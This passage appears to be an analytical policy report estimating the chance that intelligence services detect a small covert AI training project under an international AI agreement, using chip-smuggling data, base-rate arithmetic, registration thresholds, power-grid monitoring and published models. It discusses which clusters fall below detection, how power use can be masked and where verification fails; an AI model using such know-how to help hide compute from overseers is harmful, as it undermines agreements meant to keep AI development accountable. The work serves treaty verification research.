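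Smuggling also tends to be discovered late. Epoch AI notes that catching a repeat smuggler can reveal earlier shipments, so smuggling is easier to detect than to stop. Finding a shipment two years after delivery might be too late for an AI agreement, since the buyer could have finished training by then.

### Knowing that chips are missing and knowing who has them

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $31,000 a chip, the difference would pay for about 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI calls the pattern consistent with smuggling, but the trade totals don't show who bought the servers or what they were for.

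Sometimes investigators know which company imported the chips but not where they are now. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it counted the equivalent of about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, although Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none were smuggled.

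Evidence that identifies the final buyer is much rarer. Kondi searched Chinese government records for *Covert Compute* (2026), a report for C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks. She found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. She also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Kondi considers her totals almost certainly too low because she counted only chips named in the documents.

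The example project's chips would cost about $16 million, slightly more than the shipments Kondi found, so outside researchers can evidently notice trade on this scale. But those shipments were spread over three years, and the university purchases appeared in government records, where a covert project would be unlikely to list its own. Finding such buyers also takes a lot of work. C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents for an earlier investigation and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers.

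Regulators could track chips to detect when one has left its approved site. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends estimating a chip's location from the time signals take to travel between it and trusted servers, and following up leads with physical inspections. Regulators would still have to find out who had taken the chip and why, and CSET warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

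Bitcoin mining in China is another case in which outsiders could estimate a total without knowing most of the owners. Mining uses specialised computers that run around the clock, much like an AI cluster. China's government banned mining in 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share of the world total from data supplied by groups of miners. It put China's share at zero in July and August 2021, about 22% in September, and about 21% in January 2022. Miners could hardly have rebuilt an industry of that size in a month, so many had probably never stopped.

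The bitcoin network was using on the order of 10 gigawatts at the time, so a fifth of it used about 2 gigawatts, as much power as 3,000 of the example projects would use. This mining continued even though the government controlled the police and the power grid. The ban is an imperfect test of detection, though, because local officials may have known about some mines and tolerated them. The outside estimate also depended on data that miners shared with one another to earn money, and the operators of a covert AI cluster would have no such reason to share data.

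### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a country has 10,000 innocent computing clusters and one covert AI cluster. Analysts have a test, perhaps based on heat and electricity records, that flags 90% of covert clusters and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. On average, it will flag 100 innocent clusters and 0.9 covert ones, so the chance that a flag is correct is 0.9/100.9, or just under 1%.

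Before the test, the odds that a particular cluster is the covert one are 1 to 10,000. The test flags a covert cluster 90% of the time and an innocent one 1% of the time, so a flag multiplies the odds by 90, to about 1 to 111. For a flag to bring the odds to even, the test would have to be 10,000 times as likely to flag a covert cluster as an innocent one.

| Innocent clusters wrongly flagged | False alarms | Chance that a flag is correct |
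|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 47% |

If a second test of the same quality made mistakes unrelated to those of the first, it would probably flag only one of the 100 false alarms, and a cluster flagged by both tests would have a 45% chance of being the covert one. But the two tests together would catch only 81% of covert clusters.

In practice, the two tests' mistakes may well be related. A bitcoin mine gives off heat and uses electricity steadily, so a heat test and an electricity test could both flag it for the same reason. If the second test also flagged half of the false alarms, 50 would remain and the chance that a flag was correct would be only 1.6%. A tip from an employee or a suspicious chip purchase would be more useful as a second test, because it doesn't depend on how much power the building uses.

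A search can still be feasible with a hundred false alarms. Inspectors carried out hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. If ten teams each needed two weeks per site, they could visit 101 sites in about 20 weeks. That is feasible if the secret project lasts three years, but it leaves the government less time to respond. For doubtful cases, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests first requesting clarification, then moving on to focused investigations, more intrusive checks and temporary shutdowns.

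Foreign inspections might also be hard to arrange. Under MIRI's draft, an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would have to approve inspections of suspicious sites by consensus. Either country could apparently block an inspection on its own territory.

The number of alarms is also almost no evidence of whether anyone is cheating, because the analysts would expect 100 alarms even if the country had no covert cluster. They could easily conclude that a rival was breaking the agreement on a large scale when every flagged site was a bitcoin mine or a university.

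### The 16-chip threshold

MIRI's draft would require owners to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared and monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps this threshold and says that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer computers. Sixteen H100s therefore match roughly 50 to 160 such computers, and would draw about 22 kilowatts, including cooling.

The threshold follows from the draft's limits on training, which are set in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. Training runs above 10²² FLOP need approval, and those above 10²⁴ are illegal. Sixteen H100s running at a realistic but optimistic 50% of their peak speed would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper one in two years, so an undeclared cluster below the threshold would be too slow to be much use for an illegal run.

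The example project has 31 times the permitted hardware. At the same efficiency, its 500 H100-equivalents would reach the upper limit in about 23 days. In about 70 days, they could perform the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. That would leave most of a three-year project for other work.

A limit this low is difficult to enforce. By the draft's own assessment, clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 are probably also relatively easy. It is unclear how easy clusters of 1,000 are to find, and those below 100 may be quite difficult. The treaty text gives members 120 days to register every cluster above the threshold, but according to an appendix to the draft, the smallest ones are expected to take until the second year.

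Registration could still make a search much easier. If the owners of 99% of the 10,000 innocent clusters declared them, only 100 undeclared innocent clusters would remain. The same test would then produce about one false alarm, and a flag would have a 47% chance of being correct instead of under 1%. Inspectors could also establish a violation without first working out what an undeclared cluster was used for, because failing to declare it would itself break the agreement.

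The 99% figure is optimistic for such small clusters. Some owners would not know about the rule, and others would object to moving their machines. If only 90% registered, the test would produce ten false alarms, and a flag would have an 8% chance of being correct.

Negotiators could choose a higher threshold that is easier to verify. As a precedent, the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect. But a cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the draft's upper training limit in 12 days, so a threshold that high would allow the training runs the agreement is meant to prevent.

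Progress in algorithms would lower the threshold further. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If the draft's ban on research failed to slow this, a level of ability that first required 16 H100s would require about five after one year and less than one after three. If Byrnes is right that ten H100s could be enough for a new kind of AI, a dangerous cluster could already be too small to need declaring.

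### How much hardware adds to the detection rate

For a large project, hardware probably determines the detection rate. In its draft, MIRI expects that governments could locate large data centers within days or weeks, which would make λ much higher than in any of the weapons cases. For a small project, the main hardware evidence is the record of chip purchases.

The smuggling evidence can be used to estimate roughly how much purchases add to λ for the example project. If investigators expose a quarter of smuggling within about two years, the yearly rate of exposure is −ln(0.75)/2, or 0.14. A service would then have to trace the chips to the project and work out its purpose. If it succeeded in one case out of ten, purchases would add 0.014 a year to λ, which alone would give a 4% chance of detection over three years. If it succeeded in one case out of three, the chance would be 13%. Nobody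 has measured this success rate. The calculation also assumes that the project buys smuggled chips. If its organisers had bought their chips legally before an agreement took effect, there might be no crime to investigate.

Detection rates from separate kinds of evidence can be added. If the rate is proportional to staff, a team of 30 has a λ of about 0.013 a year, and adding 0.014 for purchases raises the three-year chance from 4% to 8%. However, the alternative estimate of 16% for the same team already includes a fixed minimum that covers suppliers, so adding the purchase rate to it would count chip sellers twice.

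The lower rate from the weapons programs, 0.07 a year, counts the Syrian reactor and the Russian missile as undetected, so it already allows for the lack of large structures. An analyst who starts from this rate should not reduce it again for modest hardware.

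## Comparing with published models of hidden AI projects

Two published models can help check the figures from weapons programs and small teams. The AI Futures Project has analysed how China might hide an AI project from the United States during an agreement, and two nuclear security researchers have modelled how new technology could affect the detection of secret weapons programs. Both models cover much larger efforts than the example project.

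### How much China could hide

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) sets out in full the scenario in which the two governments inspect each other's AI chips. In it, they reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The team calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, and analyzes cheating in a supplement, *Covert AI Projects*. The figures here come from the team's posts and replies, and from a passage of the supplement that a reader quoted.

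The team's central estimate is that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both governments act competently. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the range is roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million. The reader gave the median as 1.5 million, and a reply pointed out that this was before accounting for detection.

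"Unambiguous evidence" is close to the most demanding of the four levels of detection, proof good enough to act on. American analysts might correctly conclude that a project existed long before they had such proof. The range is therefore an estimate of the most China could hide from a government that waits for certainty. It does not give the chance that an intelligence service would find the project.

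One branch of the scenario follows a Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat fewer than smugglers had probably brought into China by the end of 2025. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the project would draw about 700 megawatts, or perhaps 280 megawatts with the more efficient chips expected by 2028. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, someone replying on the team's behalf said it was "very likely" that a project of that size would be detected. The team is more confident that nobody could still be hiding one in 2040, because it expects better technology by then, including reliable lie detectors. One author puts the chance that such lie detectors will arrive during the pause at about two thirds.

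### What a 10% chance of undetected success implies

The team's most useful estimate is that a covert project has about a 10% chance of reaching TED-AI undetected before 2040. TED-AI is the team's term for AI that at least matches top human experts at nearly all mental work. A commenter writing for the team gave this estimate under *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, along with an about 50% chance that the deal dissolves or seriously weakens by 2040.

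The project could fail by being too slow as well as by being detected, so a 10% chance of success by 2040 does not imply a 90% chance of detection. Let s be the chance that an undetected project succeeds by 2040, and D the chance of detection. If the two are independent, s × (1 − D) is 10%. The table shows what that implies for different values of s, assuming the search lasts ten years.

| Chance that an undetected project succeeds by 2040 | Implied chance of detection | Detection rate per year | Chance over three years |
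|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 0.23 | 50% |
| 50% | 80% | 0.16 | 38% |
| 20% | 50% | 0.07 | 19% |
| 10% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The rate from the weapons programs, 0.13 a year, falls within this range. This is weak support at best, because the range includes zero and the project in question has about a thousand times as much hardware as the example project.

Which row is most realistic depends on how much a shortage of chips slows research. In *Plan A: Suggestions for Further Work*, Larsen (2026) gives the team's best guess that a project with a tenth of the computing power would go through the final run-up to superintelligence six times more slowly, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. The team expects a covert project to have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. If the same relationship holds there, progress would be about 14 times slower, and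 the covert project would need until about 2044 to do what a leading company could do in a year. A reader of the scenario inferred almost the same dates from the Chinese branch, 2043 for TED-AI and 2044 for superintelligence.

A typical project would then miss the 2040 deadline by several years, which makes the lower rows of the table more plausible than the upper ones. The team may be relying on the project's slowness at least as much as on its detection. But the team's interval for the slowdown implies that the same work could take anywhere from 6 to 22 years, so a fast project could finish well before 2040.

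Larsen says the team members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing and "continue to have substantial uncertainty". Larsen thinks more work could improve the estimates considerably and lists several open problems. One is whether companies can prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A project that stole a finished model could skip most of the training and would need far fewer chips. Another is how much a project could gain by training its own model on a better model's answers. Most of the uncertainty about the slowdown comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving.

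### Objections from readers

One commenter on *AI 2040* cited Byrnes's worry about an algorithm that needs only modest hardware, and objected that the plan would not stop researchers from finding and publishing one. The plan could make matters worse, because it requires companies to publish their research. *AI 2040* concedes that a new paradigm would immediately reach any covert projects and that nobody could undo this.

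The team's reply is that such breakthroughs are rare. In a comment on *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, a defender of the model argued that researchers have long been able to think about brain-like designs without success, which suggests that the problem is hard. This is a reasonable argument for giving the breakthrough a low probability, but it doesn't help estimate whether anyone would detect a small project after the breakthrough, which is what matters here. Another reader suggested that governments treat the continued need for large amounts of computing as the plan's main warning sign, instead of leaving it as a background assumption.

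The same reader doubted that a government would cheat through one large, obvious violation, and expected quiet interference too minor to provoke retaliation. The reader quoted the plan's standard for checking computing power, which is 99.99% confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9% of it. Inspectors could meet that standard and still leave 0.1% of 200 million H100-equivalents unverified, or 200,000, which is enough for 400 projects the size of the example.

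Other commenters were more optimistic about detection. One thought espionage was over 70% likely to uncover a covert project with about 100,000 hidden chips, but under a different plan in which governments also destroy the factories and machines that make advanced chips. The commenter gave no time limit or method of calculation. A 70% chance over ten years implies a detection rate of 0.12 a year, while the same chance over three years implies 0.40. The commenter also doubted that the United States or China would try to cheat, since both would be afraid of AI by then. Another participant replied that each would still gain power by building something slightly stronger than the treaty allowed.

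Detection may also become more likely the longer a project runs. One commenter pointed out that, over the years, leaders and staff change, someone may have a change of heart, and intelligence agencies gather more evidence. The hidden chips also wear out, which another commenter estimated would take about five years of use. These are good reasons to expect a project lasting ten or fifteen years to be discovered, but they matter less for a project that needs only three.

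The review *AI 2040: Is It Actually a Deal?* argues that AI has no signal comparable to Cold War missile radar, and that a warning would depend on experts who often disagree. During the Cold War, each side had radar that could detect incoming missiles, and each knew that the other had it. With AI, a government could receive a correct report of a covert project and spend months arguing over it. That delay would add to the response time used to judge whether detection is timely, and a six-month allowance might be too short.

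### A model of hidden nuclear programs

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) treats hiding and finding nuclear programs as a race between two kinds of technology. Some technologies, such as 3D printing or AI that replaces scarce experts, make a weapons program easier to carry out in secret, while others, such as better satellites and automated analysis of trade data, make it easier to find. The model scores each kind, and the gap between the two scores determines the chance of detection.

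The scores have no units. Concealment, C, starts at 20 and detection, D, at 50, because experts broadly agree that detection is ahead today. The index is x = C − D, so it starts at −30. A positive value means concealment is ahead.

Concealment technology follows a logistic curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and then levels off:

C(t) = 120 / (1 + 5 exp(−gt))

Here t is the time in years, g is the growth rate and 120 is the ceiling. In the slowest scenario g is 0.23, which means doubling about every three years early on. Detection technology improves in jumps, by 5 points in year three and 4 points in year seven. Allison and Herzog chose jumps because past improvements usually followed a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's program.

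A second logistic curve turns the index into a chance of detection:

p = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(0.4x))

The 0.1 is the minimum chance that monitoring uncovers a program, however good concealment becomes. For the slowest scenario, these formulas give the following values.

| Year | Concealment | Detection | Index | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 | −30 | Over 99.99% |
| 5 | 46 | 55 | −9 | 97% |
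| 6 | 53 | 55 | −2 | 71% |
| 7 | 60 | 59 | +1 | 46% |
| 8 | 67 | 59 | +8 | 14% |
| 10 | 80 | 59 | +21 | 10% |

The chance of detection falls from 97% to 14% in three years, although concealment technology improves at a fairly steady pace. The drop is sharp because the curve is steep, and that steepness is an assumption, since nobody has measured how quickly detection fails when concealment gets ahead of it.

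The last step estimates how many programs escape. Let a be the number of secret attempts per year. (Allison and Herzog write this as λ, but it counts attempts, not discoveries.) The total over T years is:

R(T) = ∫ a(t) [1 − p(t)] dt, from t = 0 to T

The quantity inside the integral is the expected number of undetected attempts per year. In the main scenarios, a is 0.05, or one attempt every 20 years.

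### Checking the curve and the integral

When the two scores are equal, the chance of detection is 0.1 + 0.9/2, or 55%. Allison and Herzog give it as 50%, which leaves out the floor, but the difference hardly affects the results. An earlier equation in the article has a more serious error, a reversed sign that would make detection more likely as concealment improved. The published results evidently come from the equation with the correct sign, since calculating directly from that version gives about 0.16 undetected attempts over ten years in the slowest scenario, close to the published 0.17.

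In Allison and Herzog's model, R is the expected number of undetected attempts, as their list of symbols states, although they introduce it as a cumulative probability. It can therefore exceed 1. R reaches 1.44 in a scenario where fast progress in concealment leads more countries to make an attempt. They calculate the probability of at least one undetected attempt as 1 − exp(−R), which is 76% in that scenario.

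The chance that services detect a given program is the expected number of detected attempts divided by the expected total. This is different from both R and that probability. At 0.05 attempts a year, the expected total over a decade is 0.5. If the expected number of undetected attempts is 0.17, services miss 34% of attempts and detect 66%. The last column of the table gives the result for the three main scenarios.

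| Doubling time of concealment technology | Expected undetected attempts in ten years | Chance of at least one | Share of attempts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0.17 | 16% | 66% |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 23% | 48% |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 33% | 19% |

Larger and earlier improvements in detection would raise these shares to about 99%, 74% and 22%. Even a big investment in detection achieves little in the fastest scenario. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments would have to restrict the concealment technology or reduce countries' reasons for wanting a bomb.

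One justification Allison and Herzog give for their rate of 0.05 attempts a year counts only programs that were discovered, as does the list of known weapons programs. They take four secret programs that came to light between 1991 and 2024, remove two that began before 1991, and divide the remaining two by 34 years to get 0.06. If services found only half of the programs, the rate of attempts and the expected number that escape detection would both be twice as high.

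At least one of the stated sensitivities is also wrong. Allison and Herzog write that raising the floor from 10% to 15% halves R in the scenarios with the fastest growth. In their formula, R is proportional to one minus the floor, which would fall from 0.90 to 0.85, so R would fall by about 6%.

None of this undermines the model's stated purpose, which is to help people think through a technological race. Allison and Herzog describe some of its settings as "based on plausibility rather than precedent". A note on their interactive version, *The Technological Arms Race for Nuclear (In)visibility* (Allison and Herzog, 2025), calls it "a conceptual framework, not a forecast". Using the model's 66%, 48% or 19% as evidence about real detection rates would be a mistake.

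### The 90% goal for declared material

The only performance standard behind the detection curve is the IAEA's goal of about a 90% chance of detecting the diversion of a significant amount of nuclear material. Allison and Herzog infer that about 10% of undeclared enrichment would escape detection. This does not follow, because the goal is for detecting diversion, not undeclared enrichment.

Suppose a declared store holds 100 containers, and a government would have to empty ten of them to get enough material for a bomb. Inspectors who open 20 containers at random have a 90% chance of opening at least one of those ten, and they could raise that chance by opening more. They can calculate the chance in advance because they know where the store is, how many containers it should hold and how much material a bomb requires.

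Inspectors could open all 100 containers in the declared store and learn nothing about an undeclared enrichment plant in another city that uses material from an undeclared source. Finding that plant depends on spies, satellites, purchasing records and luck, and no inspectorate can set their success rate in advance. Ordinary inspections missed secret facilities in four countries while this kind of material accounting was in use. The 90% figure is also a target, so it does not show how often inspectors succeed even with declared material.

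The model does not reproduce the 90% at its starting point either. With an index of −30, the formula implies that services would miss only about one program in 180,000, which the historical record contradicts. The chance of detection equals 90% only when detection leads by about five points. In the slowest scenario, the chance falls to 90% about five and a half years after the start.

An AI inspectorate that set a similar goal for declared data centers would face the same limit.

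### Why neither model extends to 500 chips

The AI Futures Project's analysis assumes that computing power is the main driver of progress. If the team's rule of thumb for tenfold reductions in chips held for a thousandfold reduction, a project with 500 H100-equivalents would be another 216 times slower than the one in the Chinese branch. It would need about 3,000 years to do work that took a leading company one year. The rule shouldn't be trusted that far, but the result explains why the team had little reason to estimate the chance of finding such a project, since a small project is harmless in the team's model. The example project matters only if a new method makes modest hardware sufficient, which would contradict the model's main assumption.

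Scaling down the detection rate works no better. In the earlier table, the row in which half of undetected projects succeed has a detection rate of 0.16 a year. Starting from that rate, the example project's chance of detection over three years would be about 0.05% if the rate is proportional to hardware and 38% if size makes no difference. An analyst could choose something in between by making assumptions about staff, but the answer would then come from those assumptions and not from the AI Futures Project's work.

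Allison and Herzog's model has no variable for a program's size or duration. A program with 30 staff has the same chance of detection as one with 3,000 that starts on the same day. Each attempt also gets a single chance of detection, whether it lasts one year or ten, so the model cannot give a yearly detection rate or distinguish timely detection from late detection.

An analyst could try to represent a small AI project by giving concealment a higher score, but the scale has no units and nothing determines how much higher the score should be. The estimate would depend heavily on that choice, since the chance of detection is 89% at an index of −5 and 21% at +5. The 10% floor is equally hard to apply to AI. Allison and Herzog suggest that wider sampling for radioactive traces could raise it, but an AI project leaves no such traces.

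One part of their argument does apply to small AI projects. They observe that the final assembly of a nuclear weapon can be done in a small laboratory and is hard to detect, so monitoring has concentrated on the production of nuclear material, which needs large facilities. A low-infrastructure AI project would resemble the assembly stage, with no production stage before it. They also contrast steady commercial progress with occasional improvements in monitoring, which seems right for AI chips and algorithms. The detection rate for a project of a given ability may therefore fall over the life of an agreement, as that ability comes to require less hardware.

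There appears to be no published estimate of the chance that intelligence services would find an AI project with a few dozen staff and a few hundred chips. The AI Futures Project's figures are for hundreds of thousands of chips or more, and the commenter's 70% is for about 100,000. MIRI's ratings go down to 16 chips, but they rank methods by usefulness and give no probabilities.

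## Combining the evidence: a worked estimate

The example project has 30 staff, 500 H100-equivalents and a three-year plan. An intelligence service could learn of it through people, purchases, or technical traces such as heat and electricity use. The table gives a low, middle and high yearly detection rate for each channel. All nine rates are judgments, some backed by more evidence than others. They apply when an AI agreement is in force and services are looking for breaches, but nobody yet suspects this project.

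| Channel | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Purchases | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Technical traces | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

### Where the nine values come from

The low rate for people is one useful leak a year for every 6,000 people who know about the project, a little below the rate Grimes calculated from the FBI scandal. The high rate is one a year for every 100 people, which is probably too high for a project that nobody suspects.

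The middle rate for people has two parts. The staff contribute 0.01, roughly what the weapons programs imply for a team a tenth of their size. The other 0.04 comes from people around the project, such as relatives, funders, the landlord and candidates who turned down a job. Chip sellers are counted under purchases. The 0.04 is the weakest number in the table, because nobody has measured anything like it. People get the largest share of the total partly because Mulligan expects AI to make technical collection cheap but also to flood services with noise and disinformation, making human sources more important.

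The three rates for purchases are based on the exposure rate of 0.14 a year implied by Epoch AI's work on chip smuggling, and on the assumption that a service can then trace the chips to the project in 2%, 20%, and 70% of cases, respectively.

If the service has only satellite pictures, technical traces are weak evidence of a project this small. Koopmanschap and Barten report a test in which software that recognises data centers from above found every site over 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in the sample, which drew 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The example project would draw about 0.7 megawatts.

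Electricity records are much more informative, if a service can get them. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) studied how well inspectors could find undeclared chips using data from the American power grid. Most businesses use far more power by day than by night, while an AI cluster runs around the clock. Among 796 measured buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only six had a load as steady as a cluster's. If that share held for all of the roughly 492,000 American buildings of that size, inspectors would have about 3,700 to check. A more representative computer model of the same buildings gives an estimate of about eight.

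Utilities already do something similar. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing power at about 4,000 sites, each using an estimated 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility compared readings from its power lines with readings from customers' meters and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. An AI project that paid its bills would not show up as theft, but it would use about twenty times as much power as one of those sites.

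The search is harder if the cluster shares a meter with a much larger customer, because inspectors then have to visit sites. Parshall's inspection figures imply that about 21,000 American sites are large enough to mask a cluster of 128 chips and about 700 are large enough to mask one of 2,048. Interpolating between these figures gives roughly 4,000 for the example project. If inspectors visited 400 of these sites at random each year, they would have a 10% chance of finding the cluster in the first year, which is the high value in the table. With 80 visits the chance would be 2%, the middle value, and with eight it would be 0.2%.

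These calculations rely on trustworthy domestic data, which a hostile government would not supply. Even the high value is probably much too low for a project with its own meter in a country that shared reliable records.

### From yearly rates to a three-year chance

The project stays hidden only if every channel fails to detect it. If the channels work independently, the chance of this is the product of the chances of escaping each one. With the middle rates, the chance of escaping detection for three years is exp(−0.15) for people, exp(−0.09) for purchases and exp(−0.06) for technical traces. The product is exp(−0.30), or about 74%. Adding the rates first gives the same answer.

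| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total rate per year | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Detection within three years | 3% | 26% | 78% |
| Timely detection, with six months to respond | 2% | 22% | 71% |

The middle result is fairly high compared with the historical record. The dated weapons programs gave 33%, but most of them were much larger. Without the two discoveries that relied most on large objects, they gave 18%, and the three small weapons efforts gave 11%. The agreement justifies a higher estimate because it should bring inspections, protection for whistleblowers and more attention from intelligence services. An analyst who doubts that the agreement would achieve much could halve the total to 0.05, which gives 14%.

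### When one channel depends on another

Adding the rates is wrong if a service looks at purchase records and electricity use only after a person has told it where to look, because those two channels then only help to confirm a discovery. In that case, the total rate is at most the 0.05 for people, and the three-year chance of detection is at most 14% instead of 26%.

Past discoveries often came from a chain of clues. At Al Kibar, analysts used each clue to decide where to look for the next, so crediting every channel involved would count one success several times. It seems better to credit each case to the channel that produced the first lead and treat the rest as confirmation.

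Confirmation takes time, which the simple sum also ignores. Suppose that first leads arrive at a rate a, from any channel, and that the service confirms a lead at a rate b. The chance that it has done both by time t is

P = 1 − [b exp(−at) − a exp(−bt)] / (b − a)

If a is 0.10 and b is 1, confirmation takes a year on average, and the three-year chance of detection falls from 26% to 18%. At Al Kibar, confirmation took about six years.

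Dependence can also make detection more likely than the sum implies. Scher notes that even weak or unreliable signals could be useful if they prompt further investigation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that satellite pictures and open sources will help most when combined with inspections of suspect sites. Suppose two clues each have a 30% chance of turning up within three years, and neither is convincing alone. Each channel has a detection rate of zero by itself, but there is a 9% chance that the service gets both clues and can put them together. This only works if analysts who hold one clue can see the other, and the misfiled embassy report on Dimona shows that they sometimes can't.

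### Averaging the low, middle and high results

If an analyst considers the three totals equally likely, averaging the three detection probabilities (3%, 26% and 78%) gives a single figure of about 36%. Averaging the annual rates first gives 0.203 a year, which converts to a probability of about 46%.

The correct estimate is 36%, because the project faces one of the three rates for its whole life and the analyst doesn't know which. The 46% figure is the chance of catching a project that spends one year at each rate. It is higher because the chance of detection levels off as the rate rises. Going from 0.10 to 0.50 multiplies the rate by five but the probability only by three, so averaging the rates gives the high rate too much weight.

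Equal weights are probably a poor choice here. A rate of 0.50 means a 39% chance of detection each year, which is higher than any of the cartel studies found, and Harrington and Wei showed that the estimates from such studies are upper bounds. Giving the low, middle and high totals weights of 40%, 50% and 10% lowers the average to 22%.

The three totals also assume that all the channels are low together or high together. If each channel independently took any of its three values with equal probability, the average chance of detection across the 27 combinations would be 41%. Extreme results would be rare, since only one of the 27 combinations gives 3%. The channels are probably partly correlated. A disciplined organisation would be harder to detect through every channel, but the discretion of its staff has little to do with how well a utility analyzes its meters.

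### Changing the project

The next table repeats the calculation for a project with 300 staff, a project that needs only one year, and a project in a country already under suspicion. Each row changes just one assumption from the original calculation.

| Case | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example project | 3% | 26% | 78% |
| 300 staff | 15% | 43% | Over 99% |
| One year | 1% | 10% | 39% |
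| Country already under suspicion | 6% | 45% | 95% |

For 300 staff, the low and high columns multiply the whole rate for people by ten. The middle column multiplies only the part that comes from staff, assuming a larger team doesn't need ten times as many landlords or funders. If the whole rate grew in proportion to staff, the middle figure would be 81%, but the weapons record is closer to 43%.

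This calculation assumes that suspicion doubles every detection rate, which is a guess. Doubling puts the middle total at 0.20 a year, above the 0.13 from weapons programs, most of which were in countries that services already watched. Tripling the rates would give a 59% chance of detection, which is hard to reconcile with the record of those programs.

The following table ranks the inputs by how much changing each one alone moves the middle estimate of 26%, with the largest effect first.

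| Input | Values | Three-year chance |
|---|---|---|
| Rate for people | 0.005 to 0.30 | 15% to 65% |
| Rate for purchases | 0.003 to 0.10 | 20% to 40% |
| Rate for technical traces | 0.002 to 0.10 | 22% to 42% |
| Prior suspicion | None, or all rates doubled | 26% to 45% |
| Staff | 30 to 300 | 26% to 43% |
| Duration | One year to three years | 10% to 26% |

The rate for people affects the estimate far more than any other input, and it has some of the thinnest evidence. Better data on how often insiders and their acquaintances talk to foreign services would narrow the estimate more than better data on chips or electricity. The next three inputs are too close to rank with confidence, since slightly different ranges would reorder them.

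Duration comes last partly because the table measures the chance that the project is ever detected during its life. Shortening the project from three years to one cuts the chance of timely detection from 22% to 5%, a larger proportional change than most of the others.

### What finding nothing proves

Suppose an analyst gives a 10% chance that a country has a covert project like the example. Intelligence services search for three years and find nothing. If the project exists, there was a 74% chance that they would miss it. If it doesn't, they were certain to find nothing (ignoring false alarms). Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability after new evidence, gives

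0.10 × 0.74 / (0.10 × 0.74 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.076

At the middle rate, three years of silence lowers the probability that there is a project from 10% to 7.6%, so it is weak evidence that there is no project. The probability would fall to 9.7% at the low rate and to 2.4% at the high rate. Silence would have to last about seven and a half years at the middle rate to bring the probability down to 5%.

Finding nothing should also make the analyst less confident in the search, so each further quiet period is less reassuring than the last. Suppose the analyst first treated the three totals as equally likely. If a project exists and has gone undetected for three years, the low total is now the most likely, at 50%, and the high total has fallen to 12%. The chance of finding the project in another three years is then about 20%, down from 36%.

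Insiders' silence is stronger evidence that no project exists if they had reason to talk. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's term for this, "defectibility". A conspiracy is defectible if its members would lose little and gain much by exposing it. If nobody exposes a highly defectible conspiracy, that is a reason to doubt it exists. Using only the channel for people, the analyst's 10% falls to 8.7% at the middle rate and 4.3% at the high rate. An agreement that rewarded and protected informants would make their silence more informative.

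These figures concern what the service itself has found. Governments often keep discoveries secret to protect their sources, so a journalist or a smaller member of the agreement who hears nothing has learned less than the figures suggest.

### Several projects at once

An agreement may fail if even one project succeeds. If n projects run at the same time and each has an independent chance P of detection, a service finds them all with probability Pⁿ and misses at least one with probability 1 − Pⁿ.

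| Number of projects | Low (P = 3%) | Middle (P = 26%) | High (P = 78%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 74% | 22% |
| 2 | Over 99% | 93% | 40% |
| 5 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 72% |
| 10 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 92% |

Even with the high rates, at least one of five projects will probably go undetected. To have a 90% chance of finding all five, a service would need a 98% chance of finding each one. That corresponds to a detection rate of about 1.3 a year, thirteen times the middle total.

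The projects' chances of detection may not be independent. Catching one could expose a supplier that also serves others, which would improve the odds of finding them all. The detection rate is also uncertain, and a service that is good at finding one project is probably good at finding the rest. If the three totals are equally likely and apply to every project, the chance that at least one of five escapes is 91%. If each project instead had an independent 36% chance of being detected, it would be over 99%.

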